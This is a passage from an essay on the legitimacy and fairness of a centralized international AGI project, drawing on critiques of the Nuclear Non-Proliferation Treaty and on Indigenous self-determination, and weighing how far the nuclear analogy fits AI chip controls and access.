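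Outsiders usually can't tell whether an institution passes these tests, so Buchanan and Keohane also require openness. The institution must give public reasons for its most important decisions, in time for critics to respond, and release information that independent groups can use to check them. It must also let people challenge the terms of its accountability, including who may hold it to account. Buchanan and Keohane observe that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but mainly to its biggest donors.

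For Ghana, this would mean that even without a vote, it would receive the reasons for a deployment and the safety test results before the project went ahead, with time to comment. If members suspected Ghana of secret training, they would also have to show it the evidence and hear its reply before voting on its standing.

Publishing everything would help thieves and rivals, but the project could keep its model weights secret and still publish its voting rules and its reasons for penalizing a state. For sensitive tests, outside experts could examine the model under security rules. Buchanan and Keohane allow exceptions to openness but set a high bar for them. They compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic inspect the car. Britain's AISI was in effect seeking such an inspection when the White House reportedly tried to delay its access to new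 models in September 2026.

Buchanan and Keohane also allow an exception that defenders of the project might use. An institution can fail one or two of the substantive tests and still be legitimate if there is no feasible alternative and its absence would be grim enough. A race that ended in uncontrolled superintelligence would be grim. But the exception also requires reason to believe that the institution can and will correct its failings. A project with no procedure for outsiders to challenge it would have trouble meeting that condition.

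Their standard is probably too lenient for an AGI project because they designed it for institutions that generally have no coercive power of their own. They also argue that accountability requires someone who can penalize the institution when it fails. Activists and national parliaments can embarrass the World Bank or cut its funding, but they might have no such leverage over a project rich enough to do without them and strong enough to disarm their governments. If the project were open, Ghana would know what it was doing, but would still need some way to stop it, such as joint control with other outsiders over part of the supply chain.

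### Peoples without a state

Some peoples would be excluded even if their state were a member. New Zealand is one of the founding members in MacAskill's proposal, but Māori are less than a fifth of its population and would have no separate voice in the project. An equal vote inside a larger body doesn't give a distinct people a say of its own, as in Stilz's Libyan case.

Young argues that Indigenous peoples' claims should be the model for self-determination in general, rather than an exception to it. Almost no Indigenous peoples want a sovereign state. Most live among other people, often in scattered communities, and want to control their own land and resources and deal with their neighbors as equals. Schools and media in their own language matter to them, but almost none think these are enough. By the same reasoning, a Māori-language version of the AGI would be welcome but would not settle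 Māori claims.

Many Indigenous peoples also ask the surrounding state to help pay for their governments and services. Some critics say that demanding both self-rule and a subsidy is contradictory. Young replies that a right to self-rule is worth little to a people that can't afford to exercise it, particularly if past injustice made it poor. Ghana could give the same answer if it were called inconsistent for insisting on independence while asking for subsidized AI.

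Stilz also extends her view to Indigenous peoples, but a group must be territorially organized and have broadly representative institutions. Its claim is stronger if a history of oppression explains its alienation from the state. The Kurds of northern Iraq, who have their own parliament, could probably meet these conditions, but the Roma probably could not, because they are dispersed across Europe. Young's approach would suit the Roma better, since she thinks a self-governing people can consist of scattered towns and neighborhoods.

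Indigenous peoples have the same interests in self-rule and non-domination as Ghanaians do, but they would have to direct some of their claims at their own governments. Māori might reasonably fear what a New Zealand government with access to AGI could do to them, and a treaty protecting New Zealand's sovereignty would not help. Giving each of the world's thousands of Indigenous peoples a vote on deployment would be unworkable, but Young wants self-governing peoples to be able to deal with each other directly rather than through a central government, and this could work for narrower disputes. If the project wanted to build a data center that took water from a river the Navajo Nation relies on, the Navajo government could negotiate directly with the project instead of leaving the matter to the U.S. government.

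## What do critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty say is unjust about it?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the usual precedent for asking most states to give up a powerful technology that a few keep. Nearly every state has joined it, but many have long complained that it allows five states to have nuclear weapons and forbids them to the rest, that those five have not disarmed as they promised, that powerful countries enforce the rules against their enemies but not their friends, and that the other members have received less civilian nuclear technology than they expected. An answer to one complaint may not answer the others. For example, the danger of nuclear war is a good reason to keep Egypt from building a bomb, but it doesn't justify ignoring Israel's.

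### The bargain

The treaty divides its parties into two classes. Under Article IX, a nuclear-weapon state is one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China had done so. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, a little over two years before the cutoff. India first tested in 1974, so it can't join as a nuclear-weapon state unless the parties amend the treaty.

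The main duties, from the text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, are as follows:

| Article | The five nuclear-weapon states | All other parties |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | May not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states to make them | May not make or acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them |
| III | Need not accept inspections | Must accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities |
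| IV | Have an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and must help others to use it if they can | The same |
| VI | Must negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament | The same |
| VIII | Can each veto any amendment | Can veto an amendment only while on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency |
| X | May withdraw on three months' notice | The same |

Safeguards are the inspections and record-keeping the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to bombs. The treaty doesn't forbid the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to have nuclear weapons, but it doesn't grant them a right to these weapons either, and Article VI suggests that this arrangement should be temporary.

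Article VI, the treaty's disarmament clause, has no deadline. According to *Law as discursive resource* (Hamidi, 2019), the American draft of August 1965 contained no commitment to disarm. The nonaligned states, which belonged to neither Cold War bloc, got one added. India wanted a timetable but eventually settled for the vague wording.

The amendment rule in Article VIII prevents the states without nuclear weapons from using their large majority to rewrite the treaty. But Article X gave them one opportunity to use that majority, since 25 years after the treaty took effect in 1970, a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Article X also lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests.

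States without nuclear weapons had some part in the treaty's division of states into nuclear and non-nuclear classes. Hamidi studied the transcripts of the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee (1962–1969) and found that several of these states embraced the non-nuclear label. Brazil and Sweden called themselves "non-nuclear powers", and Poland's delegate denied that the status was discriminatory. For newly independent countries, forgoing nuclear weapons could be a mark of responsibility and of independence from both Cold War blocs. Hamidi argues that they strengthened the hierarchy they disliked. This weakens the charge that the five nuclear-weapon states simply imposed the two classes, although most of the states that later joined the treaty had no seat on the committee.

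### Unequal permission

Critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) object that it allows some members to have nuclear weapons and forbids the rest. The treaty does not bind countries that stay out, so the objection is to the unequal terms for joining. It is the nuclear counterpart of an excluded state's claim that it should be allowed to build AGI.

India refused those terms. It had lost a border war with China in 1962, and China tested a bomb two years later. Indian governments looked for international security guarantees, found none, and decided in 1968 not to sign. Thirty years later, after India had carried out five nuclear tests in three days, Singh (1998), in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, defended both decisions. Jaswant Singh was a senior adviser to India's prime minister, and his argument was roughly this:

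1. The five nuclear powers keep nuclear weapons because they think the weapons make them safer.
2. Every nation's security matters equally.
3. Therefore either all states should give up nuclear weapons, or India may have them too.

Singh added that many countries without nuclear weapons are protected by an ally's. NATO members, Japan and South Korea can rely on American weapons, but he thought Africa and southern Asia had no such protection. The treaty's two classes therefore hide a third, made up of countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector.

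The second premise is hard to deny, but the conclusion doesn't follow if an Indian bomb makes other people less safe. Pakistan tested its own weapons about two weeks after India did. Singh's reasoning would justify those weapons too, as well as a Bangladeshi bomb, which might worry India. The argument is a more convincing case for disarming the five recognized nuclear states than for arming India.

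Other South Asians doubted that fairness was the real motive. An article archived by South Asia Citizens Wire points out that Prime Minister Vajpayee's letter to President Clinton on the day of the first tests mentioned threats from China and Pakistan but not "nuclear apartheid". A critic in Himal Southasian rejected the idea of an "anti-imperialist" bomb and argued that India had been more secure in early 1998 than a decade before. India's motives suggest that a fairer treaty might not have kept it from testing, but they don't settle whether the treaty is fair.

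According to Hamidi, India's delegate to the Geneva negotiations, V. C. Trivedi, said that countries like his "can tolerate a nuclear weapons apartheid, but not an atomic apartheid" in their economic development. Trivedi was mainly worried about losing civilian technology, but by 1998 Singh was using the phrase "nuclear apartheid" to attack unequal security. Hamidi thinks the phrase was effective because it joined opposition to racial discrimination with opposition to nuclear weapons, two causes the nonaligned states already shared.

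The political scientist Shampa Biswas, whom Hamidi quotes, finds the phrase misleading. She argues that people who use it assert the "democratic entitlements" of sovereign states but ignore the "fundamentally undemocratic character of nuclear weapons". In her book *Nuclear Desire* (2014), she adds that pursuing these weapons has done little for the many poor people in countries such as India and Pakistan. Her objection is a reason for caution about any claim to a right to build, because equality between governments may not bring equality to the people they govern, who bear the cost of the program and the risk of war.

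### Unkept disarmament

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald writes in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that unequal rules can be fair if there is a principled reason for them. In the NPT, the reason was that the inequality would end, because the five nuclear-weapon states had promised to work toward disarmament. Tannenwald argues that the other parties signed up for a transition to a world without nuclear weapons but got a system for managing a world that still has them.

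The treaty's five nuclear-weapon states can cite a fall in the world's nuclear warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000 today. But the United States and Russia made most of those cuts under agreements with each other, and the last of these, New START, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) adds that China is building up its arsenal faster and that France has announced an expansion of its program.

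Many critics think the non-nuclear parties gave up their leverage in 1995, when the treaty's 25-year term ran out and they agreed to make it permanent. They could have extended it for, say, ten years at a time and made each renewal depend on progress toward disarmament. Singh complained that the permanent extension legitimized the existing arsenals "in perpetuity" and argued that it helped push India into testing openly.

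In return, the other parties did get a document that named the elimination of nuclear weapons as a goal, and a resolution that called on every state in the Middle East, in effect including Israel, to join the treaty. Tannenwald reports that Arab governments let the extension pass without a vote only because they obtained that resolution. Their leverage was weaker than it looks in hindsight, because most of them wanted the treaty to survive. Syria, for example, could hardly threaten to let it lapse without worrying about which of its neighbors would then build a bomb.

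A year later, the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The judges unanimously found that states must negotiate on disarmament in good faith and bring the negotiations to a conclusion. The opinion is not binding, and Singh notes that the five all criticized it. The Marshall Islands, where the United States once tested nuclear bombs, later sued several nuclear-armed states for failing to disarm. In 2016 the court dismissed the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan on procedural grounds, without deciding whether any of them had broken its obligations.

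In 2000 the parties also made a political promise to take thirteen practical steps toward disarmament, but at their next conference, in 2005, the United States and other nuclear powers refused to acknowledge any duty to take them.

This seems to me the hardest of the four complaints for the five nuclear-weapon states to answer, because it rests only on what they agreed to do. They can reply that Article VI requires them to negotiate, not to succeed, and that disarming quickly could be dangerous. Those replies are a better excuse for slow negotiations than for holding none.

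### Selective enforcement

The IAEA checks whether states without nuclear weapons are secretly building them, but no similar body verifies disarmament by the five nuclear-weapon states. Tannenwald writes that states without nuclear weapons regularly propose creating one and that the nuclear powers reject the idea. The Security Council can punish a state for building a bomb, but each of the five can veto its decisions. By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention bans the same weapons for all its parties and subjects them to the same inspections.

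The complaint about double standards usually concerns three countries.

Israel never joined the NPT and neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, though experts widely believe it has them. Egypt gave up the option of building its own and helped win Arab support for making the treaty permanent, and it has been waiting ever since for the promised progress on Israel. In 2010 the parties agreed to hold a conference by 2012 on ridding the Middle East of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. When the conference did not take place, Egypt walked out of an NPT meeting in protest. Its ambassador, Hisham Badr, had already said that Middle Eastern countries felt tricked into "giving concessions for promises that never materialized".

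India never joined either, but in 2005 President George W. Bush agreed to nuclear trade with India if it separated its civilian and military facilities and opened the civilian ones to inspection. An article published by the Council of American Ambassadors pointed out at the time that the deal would give India benefits previously reserved for NPT members without nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, made an exception for India in 2008, even though it had formed mainly in response to India's first nuclear test. India could keep its bombs and add to them. Pakistan asked for the same exception and didn't get it. It then blocked negotiations on a treaty to stop producing material for bombs.

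Iran did join the treaty. Enriching uranium, which raises the concentration of the isotope used in reactors and bombs, does not by itself violate the treaty. But Iran hid some of its nuclear work from inspectors, and the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. The United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked the country again in February 2026.

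A defender of the treaty could say that India and Israel never promised to do without nuclear weapons, so they broke no promise by building them, while Iran made that promise and accepted inspections to prove it was keeping it. This explains well why inspectors have powers in Iran that they lack in Israel, but not why India should receive the benefits of membership without the main duty, or why breaking an inspection agreement should lead to airstrikes. The contrast might also lead a government that wants a bomb to conclude that it should never have joined.

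### Narrower access to technology

For many poorer countries, Article IV was at least as important as disarmament. African and Asian governments had welcomed nuclear energy as a path to development at the Bandung conference of 1955, and Nigeria and Mexico, along with Italy, proposed the article a decade later. But a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so wider access to enrichment for power also makes it easier to build weapons.

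Exporting countries have therefore tightened their controls, and some now want states to give up enrichment and buy their fuel abroad. The United Arab Emirates promised to do so in a 2009 agreement with the United States. Many others refused. When the IAEA approved an international fuel bank in 2010, Iran's ambassador called the plan "nuclear apartheid", which was close to Trivedi's original use of the phrase. South Korea, an American ally, resented that the United States let Japan enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel while asking South Korea to do neither.

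Tannenwald compares the effect to the haves pulling up the drawbridge behind them. The complaint is partly about sharing the benefits and partly about independence. A reliable fuel bank could keep South Korea's reactors running without an enrichment plant of its own, but South Korea might still want one to export fuel or to ensure that nobody could cut off its supply.

The same concern influenced the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in 2017 but no nuclear-armed state has joined. Its supporters had lost patience with the five and wanted a treaty that imposed the same ban on every party. Its preamble nevertheless repeats the NPT's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy almost word for word. At the parties' first meeting, in 2022, anti-nuclear campaigners proposed deleting that passage because the civilian industry produces materials that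 can be used in bombs.

The clause was included because African, Asian and Latin American governments wanted it. During the negotiations, South Africa opposed any new restriction on peaceful uses, the Philippines linked nuclear energy to its economic development, and Tanzania's ambassador called peaceful nuclear technology the best innovation of the century. The treaty needed 50 ratifications to take effect and would probably have struggled to get them without such countries. Most of them had already renounced nuclear weapons in the NPT and were now doing so again, so it would be a mistake to treat their complaints about the NPT as a hidden wish for nuclear weapons.

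### The case for the treaty

Joseph Nye, a political scientist and former US assistant secretary of defense, defended the treaty's two classes in a 1985 article called "NPT: The Logic of Inequality". He returned to the subject in the Taipei Times (2005), where he admits that it would be best if nobody had invented the bomb. But some states already had it, and if all agreed to disarm, the likeliest to cheat would be secretive dictatorships. Nye argues that an impartial person who cared about consequences could accept unequal possession on four conditions:

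1. The states with nuclear weapons keep them only for self-defense.
2. They take special care to make their use less likely.
3. They use them to help preserve the independence of all states, not to build empires.
4. They reduce their arsenals as political conditions allow.

In Diplomatic Courier, Nye compares nuclear-armed states to neighbors who have wired their houses with explosives to deter burglars. An explosion would damage your house too, but dismantling the devices in a hurry would also be dangerous. You might ask the neighbors to use them only against intruders, guard against accidents, compensate you for the risk, and remove the devices when they safely can. Nye thinks the NPT contains roughly these conditions, though compensation is the hardest to find unless help with civilian nuclear energy counts.

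Nye argues that North Korea's willingness to accept the danger of building a bomb doesn't give it the right to build one, since other people would have to live with that danger too. This is a strong reply to Singh's argument. But Mexicans never agreed to live with the danger of a war between the United States and Russia either, so the reply doesn't favor the five recognized nuclear-weapon states over others unless the five meet Nye's conditions.

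In 2005 Nye judged that the treaty came close to meeting these conditions, but it has since moved further from them. Russia has made nuclear threats during its invasion of Ukraine, which is nearly the opposite of protecting the independence of all states, and the limits on the two largest arsenals have expired. Anyone who accepts Nye's defense of the treaty should now be more critical of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states than he was.

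In *Haves and Have-Nots* (2011), Christopher Ford, a former US nonproliferation official, defends the treaty on grounds that don't depend on how the five recognized nuclear states behave. He argues that if nuclear weapons could destroy civilization, it hardly matters whether countries hold them in fair proportions, and that a fair world with more nuclear powers would be worse than an unfair one that avoided catastrophe. He also sees a tension in the position of many critics, who say both that nuclear weapons are useless and that it is unjust to be without them.

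Ford is right that fairness is no reason to spread nuclear weapons, but his argument only answers the complaint that the treaty allows some states to have them and not others. The five recognized nuclear-weapon states could negotiate seriously on disarmament, and exporters could have held India to the same rules as everyone else, without any additional country acquiring a bomb.

Unfairness may also make a catastrophe more likely. Tannenwald argues that resentment makes states unwilling to accept stricter inspections, tighter rules on withdrawal and international control of nuclear fuel, even when they support the treaty's aims. In 2013, for example, Brazil's delegate opposed any step that would widen the gap between the obligations of nuclear and non-nuclear states. Tannenwald acknowledges that governments also have economic and security reasons to refuse, so it is hard to tell how much the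 resentment matters. The treaty has also survived for more than half a century despite this resentment.

Another defense of the treaty is that states without nuclear weapons benefit from each other's restraint. Argentina and Brazil, for example, each gain a good deal from knowing that the other has no bomb, and inspections make it easier for them to trust each other. This benefit does not depend on what the five recognized nuclear states do, and it probably explains much of the treaty's appeal. Nye observes that most states adhere because they believe they would be less secure if more countries had nuclear weapons.

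President Kennedy feared in the early 1960s that about 25 countries would have nuclear weapons within a decade or so. As Joseph Nye writes in Project Syndicate, only nine have them today: the original five plus Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Nye credits both the treaty and American promises to defend allies such as Germany and Japan, though near the end of his life he worried that those promises were losing their credibility. In *Will we see more nuclear proliferation?*, published in The Jordan Times, he concluded that most states accept some inequality because the alternative, "anarchic equality", is more dangerous.

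The NPT now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). That is good evidence that most governments prefer the treaty to no treaty. It is weaker evidence that they consider it fair, because a state can accept a poor bargain if the only alternative is worse. Membership is also no evidence either way about whether the five nuclear-weapon states have kept their commitments.

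### The 2026 Review Conference

The parties normally review the treaty every five years. They met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 and failed to agree on a final document, as they had in 2015 and 2022. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) gives the fullest account of the disputes that prevented agreement.

The immediate obstacle to consensus was a sentence in the final draft declaring that Iran could never seek or obtain nuclear weapons. Several diplomats said anonymously that the United States insisted on criticizing Iran in the document. Iran refused to accept the criticism, and objected that the draft no longer included an earlier passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided there was no consensus and did not submit the draft for adoption.

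Article II of the treaty already forbids Iran to acquire nuclear weapons, but it applies equally to every party without them, and only while that country remains a party. The draft sentence singled out Iran and said "never", which is hard to reconcile with the right to withdraw under Article X. Iran therefore had a reasonable legal objection, whatever its intentions. The United States also had reason to worry, because Iran had enriched uranium far beyond what civilian reactors need and was not giving inspectors full access.

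There were obstacles besides Iran. Russia opposed language about the Ukrainian nuclear power plant it occupies. The president also dropped a paragraph on North Korea's weapons, apparently because Russia objected, and dropping it upset South Korea and Japan. After the main document failed, the United States proposed adopting only the part about improving future reviews, but Russia, China and Iran opposed that too.

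The five agreed on very little except weakening their own commitments. Chatham House reports that they forced the removal of language calling on them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently. The United Nations' comparison of the drafts shows that the final version also omitted the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not mean the five may keep their weapons indefinitely. Critics had attacked the 1995 extension on this point. The other parties kept a passage urging the nuclear powers to ratify a ban on nuclear tests, despite American efforts to remove it.

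The treaty remains in force, and its obligations don't depend on the conference. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states that it was wrong to assume other states would keep their promises if the five did not keep theirs.

Iran is now considering whether to leave the treaty. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that its parliament was debating withdrawal in November, and Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026) reports that one member questioned the treaty's relevance after the attacks. On 23 November, the Russian news agency RIA Novosti reported that parliament had prepared several withdrawal bills and was waiting for a decision by the authorities. If Iran gave notice, it could plausibly cite the bombing of its nuclear sites as the "extraordinary events"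 that Article X requires. Only North Korea has withdrawn so far. Saudi Arabia has said that it would leave the treaty and build a bomb if Iran built one.

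## How far does the comparison with nuclear weapons hold for AGI?

The comparison holds in part. An AGI accident, like a nuclear war, could harm people far from the country responsible, and a few firms and governments control the inputs needed to build either technology. But a state that renounces AGI gives up more than a weapon, because it could use AGI in almost every part of its economy. The nuclear powers also check each other, while a single AGI project would have no equal to check it. On the whole, these differences weaken the excluded states' claim to build AGI and strengthen their other three claims.

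### Proposals modeled on the treaty

Researchers often use the comparison. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Proposals based on the comparison differ in how they would treat excluded states.

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement as an "NPT for AI". Under Article III of the NPT, members may export nuclear material only to states that accept safeguards. Similarly, members of the chip agreement would sell large quantities of the newest AI chips only to states with frontier AI regulation certified by an international agency. They would track these chips from the factory onward, initially using reports from six companies. Only about 1 in 400,000 chips is one of the newest AI chips, so ordinary computing would continue as before.

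Unlike the NPT, the agreement has no cutoff date. Brazil could qualify by adopting the required rules, and could then import enough chips for a frontier model if it could afford them. In principle, this is much fairer than the NPT, which denies India the status of a nuclear-weapon state because it tested too late. But Belfield expects the certifying agency to consist of US allies, without China, so Brazil might need approval from a body it had no part in. Certification would also do little for Brazil if Belfield's allied AGI project had already bought the newest chips.

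*Superintelligence Strategy* aims its nonproliferation rules at terrorists and "small pariah states", and would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need licenses, inspectors would check the chips in data centers against official records, and chips could disable themselves if moved to the wrong country. Superpowers would keep their own advanced AI, and the threat of sabotage would deter any of them from seeking a monopoly. The strategy rejects an American Manhattan Project because satellites could easily find the site and China would not wait for the United States to win. Ghana is neither a superpower nor a pariah, so it could presumably buy chips under license, but it would have to trust the licensing governments to decide fairly who counts as a pariah.

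*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) compares two more ambitious designs. In "NPT+", a few great powers keep advanced AI, agree on norms for using it, and compensate other states for going without it. In an "International Monopoly", one international body controls the most advanced AI, and even the United States and China give up building their own. The idea for this monopoly comes from the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, an American plan for an international authority to control uranium and all dangerous nuclear work.

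Emery-Xu and colleagues consider NPT+ the most feasible option because it leaves the great powers' advantages intact, but they think it would probably divide the world into haves and have-nots. An International Monopoly would treat states more equally on paper, but the researchers expect governments in the Global South to distrust it because a few states might take control of it and shut the others out.

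MacAskill's project would have a single builder, like the International Monopoly, but the United States would hold a majority of the votes. Outsiders would therefore face the inequality of NPT+ without the protection of having several rival powers.

### Separating peaceful from dangerous uses

A nuclear power station can run without using bomb-grade uranium or extracting plutonium. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points out that this lets the United States cooperate on nuclear energy with nearly 50 countries while trying to prevent proliferation. AI has no similar line between peaceful and dangerous uses. A model that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and anyone who has the model's weights can cheaply remove its safeguards.

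An excluded state has a weaker claim to build AGI than to build a nuclear reactor. Nigeria, for example, can promise to run a reactor peacefully, and inspectors can check the fuel. But it can't build an AGI that is useful only for peaceful purposes, because the same weights would also serve military ones.

A country would lose much more by abstaining from AGI than by abstaining from nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), so a country can prosper without reactors or bombs. A country without AGI might fall behind in medicine, manufacturing and research. Its claim to a share of AGI is therefore stronger than any claim to nuclear technology under the NPT.

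Remote access offers a partial solution, because a state could use AGI without holding a copy, and the project could refuse dangerous requests. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat sharing the benefits without sharing the technology itself as a main test of whether NPT+ could work. If that isn't possible, outsiders will not put up with the restrictions for long. But remote access, the safest way to share AGI, also leaves the recipient most exposed to pressure. The supplier can end it in an evening, as Anthropic's foreign customers found in June 2026, whereas an exporter can't normally switch off a reactor it has delivered.

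### Rivals that check each other

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949. By the time the NPT opened for signature in 1968, five states had tested the bomb and Israel had apparently built one in secret. Boudreaux and colleagues argue, in a study summarized by Hatz, that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading further. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it offered international control under the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union rejected the offer as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

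A world with a single AGI project would be much more like 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, than 1968, when five states had them. During the Cold War, a weak state could sometimes turn from one superpower to the other, as Egypt did when the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for the Aswan High Dam and the Soviet Union helped pay instead. If only one project had AGI, a state in Egypt's position would have nobody else to ask, so it would have a better reason than Egypt had to demand security guarantees and a say in the project's decisions.

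China could go further and argue that it should build AGI to restore the balance. This is a serious argument, though acting on it would restart the race that the project was supposed to end. Kenya could not make the same argument, because a small, late program would not restrain anyone. As Emery-Xu and colleagues observe, the tenth state to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power far less than the first.

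Several AGI powers would not necessarily treat outsiders well either. Gavin (2019), in *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age*, stresses that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to keep the bomb from others even though they were bitter enemies. If the United States and China both had AGI, Kenya could perhaps bargain with each over prices, but the two might agree that Kenya should never have its own model.

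### A gap that could widen

Once a state has enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after an attack, more of them add little to its safety. A poor country can therefore start late, build a few bombs and get most of the protection, as North Korea has done.

AI may not level off in this way. As a made-up example, suppose that an outsider is always two years behind the project. If the project's models double in some useful ability every year, they are four times as capable as the outsider's. If AI then speeds up AI research so that this ability doubles every six months, the same two-year delay comes to mean a 16-fold difference. A country could therefore fall further behind in ability even if its delay stayed the same.

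A widening gap would also make the right to withdraw from a treaty less useful. About two dozen countries keep some ability to build a bomb as a hedge, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. They can remain in the NPT and still be able to pursue a weapon if it collapses. A country that gave up frontier AI would have trouble keeping a similar reserve, because advanced chips go out of date within years or even months. After ten years, it might be free to leave the treaty but have no realistic chance of catching up. States considering abstention therefore have good reason to demand protection before they stop development, while threatening to continue still gives them some bargaining power.

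However, the gap may not widen. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that competitors have often reproduced new AI achievements within months. An AI Frontiers article argues that the strategic value of AI rises gradually with performance, so a country with somewhat worse AI is in a far better position than a country without a bomb. But the article accepts that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, the possibility that matters most for a centralized project.

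### A missing promise

The NPT at least obliges the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. Neither Belfield's agreement nor NPT+ has a similar promise that the leaders will eventually give up their advantage. The nearest thing in NPT+ is a set of norms for using advanced AI, but the leaders could follow those norms and use their power responsibly without ever giving it up.

Argentina once described the NPT as "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*. The description would fit an AGI treaty even better, because the treaty would restrain states without AGI and leave the state building it free to continue.

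For AGI, a closer equivalent to the disarmament pledge than a literal copy would be a date on which the project had to transfer control to a body representing all states. NPT+ would then be a stage on the way to an International Monopoly. A literal copy would make little sense, because most governments want AGI's benefits and would not ask the project to destroy it.

History gives little reason to expect the states leading AGI development to agree. Emery-Xu and colleagues reviewed arms control treaties since 1868 and found no clear case of major powers agreeing to stop developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The great powers banned biological weapons in 1972, but they already had nuclear weapons, which were more useful to them, and the Soviet Union broke the ban anyway. The best time to seek an agreement may be before anyone has a clear lead, since a government that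 might lose the race has its own reasons to want the winner restrained. Limits that would bind the leading powers from the start are a separate proposal, and the case for them depends on how dangerous AGI is.

### Controlling chips and copies

Chips are easier to control than nuclear materials in one respect. Belfield reports that each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in AI chip production depend on one to three companies. A single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. A handful of governments could therefore cut Brazil off from these chips without anyone else's cooperation.

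Brazil is legally free to build AGI, but that freedom is less useful in practice than the freedom to build a nuclear weapon would be if Brazil left the NPT. Pakistan and North Korea showed that a fairly poor country can make nuclear weapons with enough determination. The chip industry needed for AGI took decades and trillions of dollars to develop, and Pakistan could not reproduce it quickly however determined it was.

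Trained models are much harder to contain than nuclear weapons. A spy who steals the design of a bomb still needs uranium or plutonium, but a spy who copies an AGI's weights has the finished system and needs only enough chips to run it. If a developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall them. Hatz also notes that inspectors would have more trouble finding hidden chips than nuclear material, because chips are not radioactive.

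Leaks would weaken the case for asking states to abstain from developing AGI. If thieves could spread AGI around the world within a year, Brazil would have given up developing it in return for little lasting safety. The project's defenders could answer that even a year would be valuable if researchers used it to make AGI safer. That is reasonable, but it supports a temporary restriction better than a permanent one.

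Engineers could also design chips so that a large training run starts only after several parties approve it with cryptographic keys, an arrangement that has no equivalent for uranium. Belfield compares this to distributing a veto. Emery-Xu and colleagues imagine the great powers holding the keys, but the African Union could hold one too. The technique needs more development, and a veto for every state would probably stop all progress. Still, a few keys held by regional groups could give excluded states a real say without giving them a copy of the model.

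### Scholars who reject the analogy

Klyman and Piliero think that AI differs from nuclear weapons more than it resembles them, partly because private companies lead the field. In 2023, companies built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two. Klyman and Piliero would mostly restrict how states use AI rather than try to stop it from spreading. One precedent they draw on is the Outer Space Treaty, which lets states develop powerful space technology but forbids them to put nuclear weapons in orbit and holds them responsible for what their companies do in space. They also suggest that states could warn each other before large training runs, as the American and Soviet navies agreed to do before dangerous maneuvers.

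Excluded states would probably prefer rules on how AGI is used, which would apply equally to everyone and let newcomers build it. Such rules would protect less against an accident during training, because a developer that loses control of its AGI cannot keep a promise about how to use it.

AI Frontiers describes the nuclear nonproliferation system as essentially an export cartel, which can work only while its members control an input others can't get elsewhere. It argues that AI has no such input. Smugglers have already moved advanced chips into China, Chinese companies may eventually make their own, and better algorithms reduce the need for chips. It recommends bodies like the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common safety standards.

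These objections are strong against treating every capable model like plutonium, but weaker against a short-term restriction on the largest training runs, because smugglers would have to move an enormous number of chips undetected. Belfield also concedes that the chip agreement would make much less sense if progress stopped depending on ever more computing power. The agreement might therefore last long enough to exclude Brazil from the first AGI, but not long enough to keep AGI rare.

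*Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a conference paper, raises the political objection that states negotiated the NPT while much of the Global South was "forcefully silenced", and that African governments will not accept the same treatment now that chipmakers need their minerals. This somewhat overstates the history, since Nigeria helped propose the NPT's article on peaceful nuclear energy. But the prediction is plausible, because far more former colonies now have decades of experience with unequal treaties and have watched the nuclear powers fail to disarm.

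Hatz defends the analogy by arguing that it can be useful even where it fails. The Baruch Plan, for example, is a warning against assuming that rivals will accept a scheme that locks in one country's lead.

### Why so few countries built the bomb

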